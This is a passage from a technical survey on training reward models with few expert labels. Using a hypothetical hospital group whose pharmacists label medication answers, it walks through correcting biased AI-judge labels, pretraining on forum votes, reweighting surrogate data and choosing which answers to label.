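| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The last row is for a real judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It agreed 62% of the time with a larger model used in place of people.

DDPO clearly beat training on the mixture, but the experiments lack the comparison a developer needs, which is a policy trained on the 20% of true labels alone. If the labels split evenly, flipping 40% of them at random leaves a correlation of only 0.2 with the true labels. For estimating an average, 100 human labels with the unweighted correction would then be about as useful as 63 alone, and even the best weight would make them only as useful as 104. If training behaves similarly, the true labels alone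 might have done as well as DDPO or better. Random flips are also an easy kind of error, because they weaken the judge's preferences without favouring long or friendly answers.

DIPO also beat its own baseline on mixed labels, scoring 71.7% against 66.2% on summaries. An older offline version of IPO reached 73.1% without correction, though Xia and colleagues don't consider the two directly comparable.

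Pham and colleagues did include the missing baseline. They had 1,250 human-labelled image pairs and 3,750 pairs labelled by a vision-language model, which agreed with people about 80% of the time. These are the scores of the trained image generators on PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference:

| Labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
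| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The formula predicts a modest gain at 80% agreement, but one result doesn't fit. When Pham and colleagues took the AI labels from CLIP, which matched people only about half the time, the corrected SD1.5 model still scored 21.90. Labels that are no better than chance can't provide information about what people prefer, so part of the gain on SD1.5 probably came from some other effect of the extra training pairs. On SDXL, the CLIP labels gave 22.57, the same score as human labels alone.

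### Weighting many judges against human comparisons

Cai and colleagues let the data choose how much to rely on the judges. DIAL ranks a fixed list of language models. It estimates each judge's position effect $b$ and its scores for the models, then extracts the direction the judges have in common. The main version assumes that the human scores lie along that direction, so the human comparisons only have to determine one number, its scale. Training minimises

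$$\ell_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{judges}},$$

where each term is an average loss. At $\lambda=0$, DIAL uses only the human comparisons. As $\lambda$ grows, the judges determine the ranking and people set only the scale. DIAL chooses $\lambda$ by approximating how well each candidate would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

The paper also gives a condition for when the judges help. Ranking $N$ models from $n$ human comparisons alone gives an expected excess loss of about $(N-1)/(2n)$. Using $d$ directions from the judges reduces this to $d/(2n)$ but adds an error $\Delta_M$ if the human scores don't lie exactly in those directions. The judges therefore help if

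$$\Delta_M<\frac{N-1-d}{2n}.$$

With 20 models, one direction and 400 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0225, and it falls to 0.00225 with 4,000 comparisons. So a judge panel that helps at first can become a hindrance as human labels accumulate.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, showing every pair in both orders. On Chatbot Arena data covering 20 models, DIAL's ranking agreed well with the held-out human ranking even with few human comparisons. The human-only method needed 800 comparisons before it gave finite scores in every trial. With only 2,000 judge comparisons, the version that relied fully on the judges hardly improved as human labels accumulated, while the version with an adjustable weight kept improving.

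A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared before, so these savings on a list of 20 models don't transfer directly. The hospital group can still follow DIAL in estimating the position effect from swapped pairs and using held-out target labels to choose the judge's weight.

### Why a judge rarely doubles the target labels

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

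For right-or-wrong labels, the limit follows from the effective-sample formula. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and the developers want to estimate $p$. They draw the answers for true labelling at random and have unlimited verdicts from a judge that also says only "right" or "wrong". The judge's verdicts agree with the truth at most a fraction $p$ of the time, but correlate positively with it. The correlation is then highest if the judge catches every wrong answer and wrongly rejects an equal number of right ones. It rejects $2(1-p)$ of all answers, which gives

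$$\rho^2=\frac{2p-1}{2p},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}=2p\,n.$$

Since $p$ can't exceed 1, the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. If the policy states the right dose 95% of the time and a judge of doses is also 95% accurate, 400 pharmacist labels combined with the judge are worth at most 760 labels alone. If half the judge's mistakes are wrong rejections and half are wrong acceptances, they are worth about 516.

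The limit depends on all the assumptions. A judge more accurate than the model can exceed it, and so can a judge that is reliably wrong, because developers can reverse its verdicts. A judge that outputs a probability may also do better, since it can separate doubtful answers from clear ones.

Noise in the preference labels also limits how much even an excellent judge can help. Suppose a pharmacist picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. A judge that always picks the better one will agree with the pharmacist on 80% of pairs. If the choices split evenly, the correlation between them is 0.6, and 400 labels used with the judge are worth 625 used alone. Making them worth 800 would take 85% agreement, which is more than the noise in the pharmacist's choices allows.

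The limit on evaluation applies only partly to training. A model with a few weights learns each of them from an average over pairs, so in large samples the formula applies to each weight, with its own correlation. A judge can therefore save many labels on tone and almost none on drug interactions. But the limit applies only if developers require an unbiased result. If they accept a small bias, they can save more labels, as in the earlier calculation with a known bias, but they risk being wrong about its size. Judge labels can also help a network learn useful features before it sees any target labels, a benefit the formula leaves out. But a large network can also exploit the correction and do worse than the formula predicts.

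### When to drop the judge

The group should compare the judge's value with that of a few more hours of pharmacists' time. On drug interactions, even with the best weight, the judge only makes 100 labels as useful as 111. At five minutes per pair, pharmacists could supply the other 11 in under an hour. The correlation of 0.31 is uncertain because it comes from only 100 pairs, but a rough 95% interval puts the gain between 2 and 30 labels, and even 30 would take only two and a half hours. It therefore makes sense to drop the judge for interactions. For dosing, the judge adds the equivalent of about 100 labels, or more than eight hours of work, so it is worth keeping with a weight of about 0.6.

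The group should also drop the judge if it can't reconstruct how the double-labelled pairs were chosen, or if a few of those pairs carry most of the weight after adjusting for a different policy. In either case, the correction would be unreliable and the judge's bias would carry over into training. The group should do the same if cross-validation puts $c$ near zero, or if a reward model trained with the corrected loss does no better on held-out target labels than one trained on the pharmacists' labels alone.

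## Training on abundant data first and adapting to the target

An AI judge that is too unreliable to label drug-interaction questions may still help a network learn to read medical answers. Data collected for other purposes, such as votes on a public forum, may also help. Developers can train the network on such data first, then adapt it with the target labels. The theory of low-dimensional adaptation gives conditions under which this reduces the number of target labels needed. Most of the experiments below adapt with thousands of labels, not hundreds.

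### Pretraining on forum votes

In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed preference model pretraining, which trains a model on votes from public forums such as StackExchange and then fine-tunes it on human preferences. According to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), this lowered the number of preferences needed for fine-tuning, and comparing two answers worked better than ranking several. However, the 2021 experiments used only 5,000 human preferences and tested the models on the same kind of data.

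*WorldPM* repeats the idea on a much larger scale. For each StackExchange question, the researchers drew two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with more as the chosen answer. They trained language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the resulting set of about 15 million pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and each pair only once.

They had first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives accuracy on Chatbot Arena users' votes, on questions with checkable answers, and on RewardBench. ArmoRM is an existing open reward model.

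| Training data | Arena votes | Checkable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| StackExchange, mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 |

The model learned as much about general preferences from votes on mathematics alone as from votes on every subject, so the hospital group probably doesn't need a pharmacy forum. But the result also suggests that training on votes mostly gives a model a general idea of a good reply, and the group's reward model needs something else to judge replies about drug interactions.

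The benefit of training on more votes depended on the kind of judgment. On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contained a planted error or was well written but off topic, the loss fell steadily for models of every size. On mathematics, code and factual questions, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. On subjective preferences, neither more votes nor larger models brought a clear improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the subjective tests reward stylistic features, such as length and richness, that had less effect on the model's scores after more training.

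The friendly answer with a dangerous dose of paracetamol resembles the adversarial tests, so the group could hope for the most improvement there. Pharmacists' preferences about tone are more like the judgments that didn't improve.

Those results are for the models before any adaptation. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy was more than 5% higher on many important subtasks than when they started from the same language model without training on the votes. The gains grew with the scale of the pretraining and were larger when there were fewer labels, exceeding 10% on some subtasks. The trend with fewer labels is encouraging for a group with 400 labels, although the smallest dataset tested was 17 times as large.

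Forum votes add information that the target labels lack, since they record other people's judgments of other answers. But votes also depend on how the forum works. An early reply, for example, has more time to collect votes than a better one posted a week later. The group wouldn't have to pay for the pretraining, because Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, which was pretrained on forum votes, is publicly available. The group would need to compare it with the plain Qwen model of the same size, since a 72-billion-parameter network might beat the group's current one even without training on votes.

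### Pretraining without any judgments

*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* trains reward models on preference pairs made from web documents, without human labels. The beginning of a document is the prompt, and possible continuations are the answers. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text improved scores on both versions of RewardBench for models of several families and sizes.

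The signal here is presumably which continuation belongs to the document, and that could suit medication better than it first appears. For example, the opening of the patient leaflet for warfarin could be followed by either its own list of interactions or the list for cetirizine. A model can only choose correctly if its features encode which drug the leaflet describes. Labels from raters who ignore interactions don't train a network to do that. It's a guess that this would work with leaflets, but the group could test it without using any pharmacist labels.

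POLAR (2025) pretrains a reward model to tell policies apart. Developers always know which model wrote an answer, so labels for this task are free. In a simple version of the objective, the network sees a reference answer $y_0$ from one policy, another answer $y$ from the same policy and an answer $y'$ from a different one, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y;y_0)-r(x,y';y_0)\big).$$

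This reward measures how much an answer resembles the reference. If one policy always warns about drug interactions and another never does, the network can learn to detect warnings. The objective doesn't indicate which policy is better, so that information has to come from target labels or a reference answer written by a pharmacist. A greeting that one policy always uses identifies it more reliably than a correct dose does, so the features may describe style in much more detail than medical content.

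### A second loss on the same pairs

An auxiliary loss needs no extra data. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, keep the word-predicting layer beside the new reward layer, so that one network serves as both reward model and policy. They train both on the same preference pairs by minimising the sum of the usual reward loss and the DPO loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}},$$

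with $\alpha=0.2$. The second term trains the network's predictions at every token of the answer, while the first gives it only one score per answer.

The second term adds no judgments beyond those in the first. Liu and colleagues describe it as regularisation that keeps the network's internal features from degrading. This fits the earlier point that a policy loses information about a drug's name less easily than a reward model does.

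These are the accuracies for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Training pairs | Reward loss only | With the policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 13,543 | 64.3% | 76.4% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 12,915 | 69.5% | 70.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19,466 | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| Beaver Safe | 47,625 | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| Alpaca human preferences | 8,722 | 58.4% | 60.8% |

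Average accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.1%, almost entirely because of two datasets. The Phi-2 model with the policy loss also picked an AI judge's favourite of four answers 33.8% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary reward model and 25% by chance. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 73.2% to 76.5%, but those runs used three times the baseline's learning rate, which may explain part of the gain.

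Adding the policy loss also made the models overfit sooner, so training had to stop early. Finding the stopping point takes labels. A group with 400 labeled pairs has few to spare, but it could choose the number of steps by cross-validation and then train once on all 400.

### Synthetic pairs in embedding space

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, multiply the labelled pairs instead. Their method, LENS, starts from the embedding of each answer, the 4,096 numbers in the last layer of a frozen language model after it has read the prompt and the answer. A variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, reduces these to 16 numbers $z$. Its training also pushes the compressed versions of chosen and rejected answers apart. LENS then adds random noise $\eta$ and decodes the result into a new embedding,

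$$\hat e=g(z+\eta),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\,0.01\,I).$$

The new embedding keeps the old one's label. A small reward head then learns from the real and synthetic pairs together, and nobody has to generate or read new text.

In a test with 1,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and the Skywork reward model scored the picks. The average score rose from 1.43 without synthetic data to 2.20 with eight times as much data. Writing new answers and labelling them with a reward model trained on over 100,000 pairs raised it only from 1.49 to 1.93, although those labels contained far more outside information. With 100 real pairs, fourfold augmentation raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. No people judged the answers in these comparisons.

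LENS adds no information to the labels beyond the assumption that answers close together in the compressed space deserve the same label. Adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped, so the choice of space matters. When the researchers checked the synthetic pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, 93.9% kept the original order. The assumption is risky for medication advice, because "take it with ibuprofen" and "don't take it with ibuprofen" may have similar embeddings and opposite labels. As with other surrogate data, ordinary regularisation might help as much.

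Tao and colleagues say that their theory supports the method whenever there are more than about 66 original pairs. The proof appears to get this backwards. It compares two upper bounds on the error, and with the constants they estimated, the bound with unlimited synthetic data is smaller than the bound without any if

$$0.366\,N^{0.24}<1,$$

where $N$ is the number of original pairs. This holds below 66 pairs, not above. At 400 pairs the left side is about 1.5, so the bound is worse with synthetic data. The experiments still show gains at 1,000 pairs, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

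### Weighting examples by their effect on the target

Pretraining weights every surrogate example equally, although some are much closer to the target than others. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* learns a weight $w_i\ge0$ for each example, chosen so that a reward model trained on the weighted data has a low loss $L'$ on a small target set.

The idea is easiest to see when training consists of one step of size $\epsilon$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss and $g'$ the gradient of the target loss, then for a small step

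$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i}\approx-\epsilon\,g_i^\top g'.$$

The algorithm gives an example more weight if training on it lowers the target loss, and less if training on it raises that loss. A single step can't show how examples interact later in training, so the algorithm differentiates through longer segments, typically 5–10% of a run. It updates the example weights after each segment, then continues training. At the end of the run, it starts again from the original model. Very short segments made the results significantly worse.

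Most experiments trained a model with half a billion parameters on Arena users' preferences. One target was a set of 6,796 pairs in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or by checking the answers. Trained on 155,577 unweighted Arena pairs, the model had a loss of 0.663 on a separate test set, hardly better than the 0.693 of random guessing. Training with learned weights on the pairs lowered the loss to 0.557. In a separate comparison with methods that score each example and discard the worst, weighting had a loss of 0.578, and the best of the other methods had 0.619.

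Discarding most of the data introduced a new bias. In the full set, people preferred the shorter answer in 40% of pairs. One method, TracIn, kept the tenth of the data it rated most useful, and in that tenth people preferred the shorter answer in 81% of pairs. The model trained on it had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. A group that filters surrogate data automatically should therefore check whether filtering has skewed simple features such as length.

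Weighting also made AI labels useful. When all examples counted equally, adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones didn't improve on the human labels alone. With learned weights, the combination did better than either source. However, the model tended to overfit the target set. With 3,000 expert comparisons as the target and all the Arena data for training, the test loss fell for the first few updates and then rose, while the loss on the 3,000 comparisons kept falling.

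In an experiment with a base of 33,000 Arena pairs, reserving 250 target pairs for choosing the weights and using the rest for ordinary training gave the lowest test loss at every label budget from about 1,700 to 6,796. The experiment doesn't cover a budget of 400 labels, where the same reserve would leave only 150 for training.

Weighting the examples can take far fewer learned parameters than there are examples. One version computes each weight from an embedding of the pair, using 4,609 parameters. It worked about as well as learning a separate weight for each example, and the rule it learned on a small model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. Even 4,609 parameters are too many for the hospital group to trust, so the group could start with three, one for each type of question.

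Weighting can remove bad labels but can't correct them. If the judge labels some interaction questions correctly, the group can give those more weight. If its labels are wrong in the same way on every interaction question, the best weight for all of them is zero, and the pharmacists must supply the correct preferences. The target loss doesn't have to match the training loss, so the group could give errors on interactions five times the weight of errors on routine questions.

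### How much of the network to train

*Limited Preference Data?* has some direct evidence on what to freeze. These are the scores with 1,000 real pairs and no synthetic ones, again for the best of 16 answers according to Skywork:

| Trained part | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 8-billion-parameter network | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| Two-layer head, everything else frozen | 1.43 | 0.78 |

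Training only the small head worked about as well as training the whole network. All three started from an ordinary instruction-following model, so the results don't show what to freeze after training on a surrogate, when freezing is riskier. If the earlier comparison of frozen features suggests that training on the surrogate erased distinctions, the group should go back to the original pretrained features or unfreeze some layers.

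Counting parameters is a poor guide to how large an adapter the labels can support. The two-layer head has about a million parameters, and 1,000 pairs were enough to train it usefully with early stopping. What matters is how far the labels can move each one. Suppose the group starts from the surrogate's weights $u_s$ and adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|u-u_s\|^2$ to the total loss on its target labels. If $h_i$ is the curvature of that loss in direction $i$, the weights move a fraction

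$$\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}$$

of the way from the surrogate's value to the one that fits the labels best. The sum of these fractions is the effective number of weights, $d_{\text{eff}}$. By the earlier formula, noise in the labels then raises the expected loss by at most about $d_{\text{eff}}/(2n)$. If the group can accept an increase of 0.02 with 400 labels, it can afford about 16 effective weights.

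A rank-8 adapter on two large matrices in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million parameters, so keeping its effective number of parameters near 16 would require a very strong penalty or very few training steps. A sensible approach starts with two numbers that rescale the surrogate's score, then adds a linear correction on frozen features, and unfreezes layers only if cross-validation shows a clear gain at each stage.

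### How strongly to hold on to the surrogate

When developers adapt a trained model, the penalty $\lambda$ replaces the mixing weight. For a single average with a noise variance of 1, adaptation with $n$ target labels gives the surrogate's estimate a weight of $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$. This equals the best mixing weight from the earlier calculation when $\lambda$ is the number of target labels that would give an estimate as accurate as the surrogate's. That number was 100 at a bias of 0.1.

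In the hospital's pilot the judge was worth about three labels on interactions and at least 50 on dosing, so no single $\lambda$ suits both. If the group sets $\lambda=50$ for every type of question, and we treat each type as a separate average, then 100 labels on interactions still leave a third of the judge's 18-point bias, or six points. At $\lambda=400$ they would leave 14 points. Cross-validation on overall accuracy could easily favour a large value, since half of the pilot's questions are about dosing, where the judge does well. The group should leave a small correction for interactions unpenalised and penalise the rest.

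Few developers add this penalty explicitly, but a low learning rate or early stopping has a similar effect. Even without either, a surrogate's preferences can persist after fine-tuning. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* illustrates this with a linear regression that has two important features and many weak, irrelevant ones. Fine-tuning continues until the model fits the target labels perfectly. For one important feature with variance 1, about $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$ of the surrogate's error remains, where $\lambda$ now measures the combined strength of the irrelevant features.

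The model can fit the target labels by adjusting thousands of incidental details while barely changing the coefficient that is wrong. A reward model could likewise match all 400 pharmacist choices by memorising turns of phrase, yet still score interactions as leniently as the judge did on every new question. The paper proves that, in this setting, choosing the best subset of the surrogate data removes the error as that data grows. But the proof assumes that about half of the surrogate labels are correct and that the search finds the best subset.

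### Signs that the surrogate's preferences have survived

Accuracy on the adaptation labels can't reveal this problem, but a few small-scale checks might. They follow from the argument above and haven't been tested experimentally yet.

The group can train the adapter in five folds, score each pair with the adapter that didn't see it, and then fit

$$P(\text{pharmacist picks A})=\sigma\big(a\,\Delta_{\text{adapted}}+c\,\Delta_{\text{surrogate}}\big),$$

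where the two $\Delta$s are the reward gaps before and after adaptation, as labelled. A clearly negative $c$ means that subtracting some of the surrogate's preference would improve the predictions, so too much of it is left. A positive $c$ means that adaptation threw away something useful. The group should fit this separately for interactions, although with 100 pairs it will detect only large effects.

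The group can also check the adaptation without new labels. It adapts two models with the same 400 comparisons, one first trained on the judge's labels and the other on forum votes, and runs both on thousands of new pairs. If the models disagreed on 30% of these pairs before adaptation and still disagree on 26% afterwards, most of the disagreement comes from their initial training, and the pharmacists' labels have changed little. Agreement would be less informative, because the judge's labels and the forum votes may contain the same mistake.

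The most direct check is to take 200 good answers about interacting drugs, delete the warning from each and measure how far the adapted score falls. On interaction questions, the choices in the pilot correspond to reward gaps of about 2.2 for the pharmacists and 0.9 for the judge. If the average fall is close to 0.9, the model has probably kept the judge's preference. The group would then have to weaken the penalty for interactions or, if that only makes the scores noisier, ask the pharmacists to label more interaction questions.

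## Deciding which answers should get the target labels

Suppose the pharmacists agree to label another 200 pairs. The hospital group can draw these from the judge's 60,000 pairs or generate new answers. The best source depends on what the labels are for:

| Source of the pairs | Useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the existing pairs | Measuring the judge's average bias | Rare errors |
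| Pairs on which several reward models disagree | Fitting a reward model with fewer labels | Errors that all the models share |
| New answers from the current policy | Training a labeller for that policy's answers | Errors that appear only after more training |
| Pairs that a simple rule flags as risky | Collecting examples of a known, rare error | Errors that nobody thought to flag |
| Answers that training on the judge would favour | Correcting the judge before training on it | Good answers that the judge underrates |

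### Random pairs and uncertain pairs

The group can calculate averages without weighting only if it chooses pairs at random. However, 200 random pairs have only an 18% chance of including an error that occurs in one pair in a thousand. Most random pairs would also add little to the reward model, because it already predicts them well.

To find pairs it predicts less well, the group can train several small adapters, each on a different random resample of its labels, and compare the reward gaps they predict. If their average prediction gives answer A a chance $p$ of winning, and the predicted gaps have variance $v$, the value of one more label is roughly proportional to

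$$p(1-p)\,v.$$

The first factor is the Fisher information in a comparison, and the second measures how uncertain the gap still is. Suppose the adapters predict an average gap of 0 between two answers about storing insulin, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an average gap of 2 between two answers about an interaction, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The products are 0.01 and 0.24, so the interaction label is worth about 24 times as much, even though its average gap corresponds to an 88% preference for one answer. A group that only looked for predictions near 50% would choose the insulin pair.

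Wu and Sun (2023) analyze a similar rule theoretically in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. Their algorithm collects a comparison only when randomly drawn plausible reward models disagree enough about the pair. They report a near-optimal trade-off between the number of comparisons and the reward lost while learning. The algorithm also compares a sample from the newest policy with one from an older policy, because two samples from the same policy become too similar as training makes it more predictable.

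Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every adapter starts from the judge's labels and none of the 400 comparisons contains an invented dose, they may all confidently prefer an answer that contains one. The group would then never ask a pharmacist about that answer.

### The 2024 proxy labeller

*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of labels for the current policy's own answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on a seed set of about 3,000 conversations and had it write four answers to each of 16,800 new prompts. They used GPT as the expert to score a small subset of the answers, then trained a second copy of Llama-2 to imitate these scores and used it to score the rest. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair for the policy.

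With about 1,700 GPT scores, this labeller produced 15,000 preference pairs. Training on them improved the policy by more than one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2 and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Making pairs directly from the same scores improved it by less than 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that a small budget is better spent on training a labeller than on labelling the policy's training data directly.

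Scoring the seed conversations was less efficient than scoring the policy's own answers. People had written the seed answers and most were good, so the scores were heavily skewed. After balancing the scores, the researchers had only 200 of the 3,000 left for training the labeller.

They also tried choosing a diverse subset, so that every unlabelled answer had a labelled one nearby in the model's embedding space. With 1,700 scores, two versions of this improved MMLU results by 1.38 and 1.26 points, compared with 1.00 for random selection. The standard deviations ranged from 0.25 to 0.55, so the advantage may be noise.

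More labels didn't always help either. With random selection, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.61 points at 400 scores, 1.42 at 1,200 and 0.86 at 4,800, although the labeller's accuracy kept rising. At 400 scores, which is the hospital group's budget, the MMLU result fell by 0.83 points. The models are old, and no people labelled the answers. Galatolo and Beloucif's later comparison had mixed results, so training a labeller isn't always the better use of a small budget.

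### Flagging rare cases

Medical researchers often need to find patients with a rare condition in a large set of records. A diagnosis code is an easy-to-obtain hint, but only a clinician who reads the record can be sure. In *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records*, Tan and Heagerty (2019) use such hints to decide which records the clinicians should read.

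In their example, 10% of patients have the condition. The hint flags 40% of these patients and 5% of the others, so about 47% of flagged patients have the condition, compared with 6.6% of unflagged ones. If clinicians read 250 flagged and 250 unflagged records, they find about 134 cases. They would have to read 1,340 randomly chosen records to find as many.

A good flag rarely marks non-cases, even if it misses many cases. Tan and Heagerty simulated two flags with the same area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random case ranks above a random non-case. For a condition affecting 5% of patients, a classifier needed labels on 3,000 randomly chosen records to reach an AUC of 0.85. When half the labeled records were flagged and half were not, it needed 1,500 labels with a flag that wrongly marked 5% of healthy patients, and 2,500 with one that caught more cases but wrongly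 marked 34%.

They then tested the method on radiology reports, using diagnosis codes as the flag for spinal fractures. With 250 labelled reports, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 when the sample had the same mix of flagged and unflagged patients as the population.

The hospital group could flag pairs in which the patient takes an interacting drug and the judge prefers the answer without a warning. Suppose the judge makes a dangerous mistake on 2% of all pairs, and the rule flags half of those pairs and 5% of the rest. If the pharmacists reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs, they would find about nine dangerous mistakes, compared with about two in 100 random pairs.

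But the judge's error rate in this sample is 9%, not 2%. To correct the estimate, the group has to weight each label by the inverse of its known selection probability, as in the debiased loss. Unflagged pairs then count 16 times as much as flagged ones, so a single dangerous mistake among the 50 unflagged pairs raises the estimated rate by 1.9 percentage points. In Tan and Heagerty's simulations, the weighted estimates of accuracy were noticeably biased with fewer than about 150 validation records. With larger samples, sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged records was about as precise as random sampling, but taking three flagged records for every unflagged one was noticeably less precise. The pharmacists' held-out set should therefore remain a random sample.

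To estimate the judge's average bias, the group should favor flagged pairs less strongly. The variance of the weighted correction is lowest when each pair's selection probability is proportional to the square root of its expected disagreement rate. If the judge disagrees with the pharmacists on 64% of the flagged fifth of pairs and on 9% of the rest, flagged pairs should have $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.7 times, the chance of selection. This lowers the variance by a fifth compared with random selection, so 400 labels are as useful as 500 random ones. Choosing only flagged pairs would leave the judge's bias on the other four-fifths unknown.

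### Labelling what optimisation would favour

Flags only work if someone knows what to look for. Dandapanthula and colleagues, whose corrected rubric for clinical notes came up earlier, instead use optimisation to find answers that the judge may overrate. In their protocol, developers choose a distribution $\rho$ and have experts label answers drawn from it. They then use the labels to correct the judge before training the policy on it.

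Let $r^\dagger$ be the target reward and $\hat r$ the corrected judge's reward, with $\pi^\dagger$ and $\hat\pi$ as the policies that maximise them under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The regret is how much lower $\hat\pi$ scores than $\pi^\dagger$ on the target reward minus the penalty. The paper proves that

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho\big(r^\dagger-\hat r\big).$$

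The variance is the recalibration error, which measures how far the corrected judge still differs from the target on answers drawn from $\rho$, ignoring any constant difference. The coverage factor $C$ compares $\rho$ with every policy on a path from $\hat\pi$ to $\pi^\dagger$. It is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under one of these policies to its probability under $\rho$.

The proof moves gradually from one reward to the other, with $r_t=(1-t)\hat r+t\,r^\dagger$. The regret equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\dagger$, and this divergence is

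$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}\big(r^\dagger-\hat r\big)\,dt,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the best policy for $r_t$. Each variance under $\pi_t$ is at most $C$ times the variance under $\rho$, and the integral of $1-t$ is one half.

Suppose a trained policy would invent a dose in 20% of its answers, but the current policy does so in only 0.1%. If the group labels the current policy's answers, $C$ is at least 200. If it instead labels answers from a distribution with invented doses in 10% of answers, $C$ can be as low as 2. Before any correction, the bound is about the same in both cases, because the variance grows as the coverage factor shrinks. But 100 labeled answers from the current policy probably contain no invented doses, while 100 from the other distribution contain about ten, which the group can use to reduce the remaining error.

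### The envelope distribution

Nobody knows $r^\dagger$ in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a set of rewards close to the judge's. Each reward has its own optimal policy. For each answer, the researchers take the highest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. They call the result the envelope distribution.

Suppose there are only two plausible rewards. The policy for the first gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the policy for the second gives them with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The envelope takes the highest probability for each answer (0.9, 0.1 and 0.6) and divides it by their sum, 1.6, which gives about 0.56, 0.06 and 0.38. No answer is then more than 1.6 times as likely under either policy as in the sample for labelling. Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no other distribution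 has a lower highest ratio. Any other distribution would have to give at least one answer less weight, which would raise the ratio for that answer above 1.6.

The set in the paper contains every reward whose difference from the judge's has a standard deviation of at most $M$ and a range of at most $S$. The standard deviation is over answers from $\tilde\pi$, the policy that training on the uncorrected judge would produce. If $\tilde\pi$ gives an answer with probability $s$, the envelope is

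$$\rho^*\;\propto\;\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\beta}},\qquad \sigma(s)=\min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\,S\right\}.$$

Here $\sigma(s)$ is the most that this one answer's reward can rise within the limits. The formula gives the answer's probability after that rise. Developers can calculate this probability from $\tilde\pi$ alone. They have to train that policy first, which takes computing time but no target labels.

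Developers can sample from the envelope by drawing answers from $\tilde\pi$ and accepting rare ones more often. With $S/\beta=3$ and $M$ at least half of $S$, they would accept about 9.5% of draws of an answer that has a probability of 50% under $\tilde\pi$, and about 84% of draws of one that has a probability of 1%. This can become impractically slow for larger values of $S/\beta$. In one of the paper's simulations with five possible outputs, each accepted sample would need about 240,000 draws.

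The alternative is to train a policy on the judge's reward plus a bonus for rare answers. The optimal policy for this sum is exactly the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues did this successfully in small simulations where they could list every output, but ordinary training methods often failed there when the KL penalty was weak. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for a full language model.

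### A hundred rare bad outputs

The paper's stylised theorem shows how large the saving can be. It assumes one good output, which the judge scores correctly, and $K$ bad outputs, which the judge overrates. The current policy produces a bad output with probability $\varepsilon$, spread evenly over the $K$. Each label corrects the judge's score for the labelled output only.

Take $K=100$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a failure probability of $\delta=0.05$. The theorem says that labels on the current policy's outputs can still leave the error in place if their number is at most

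$$\frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{K}{8\ln(1/\delta)}\approx 71{,}000.$$

If training pushes hard enough against the KL penalty, drawing from the envelope corrects every bad output with 95% probability once the number of labels reaches

$$2(K+1)\ln\frac{K}{\delta}\approx 1{,}540.$$

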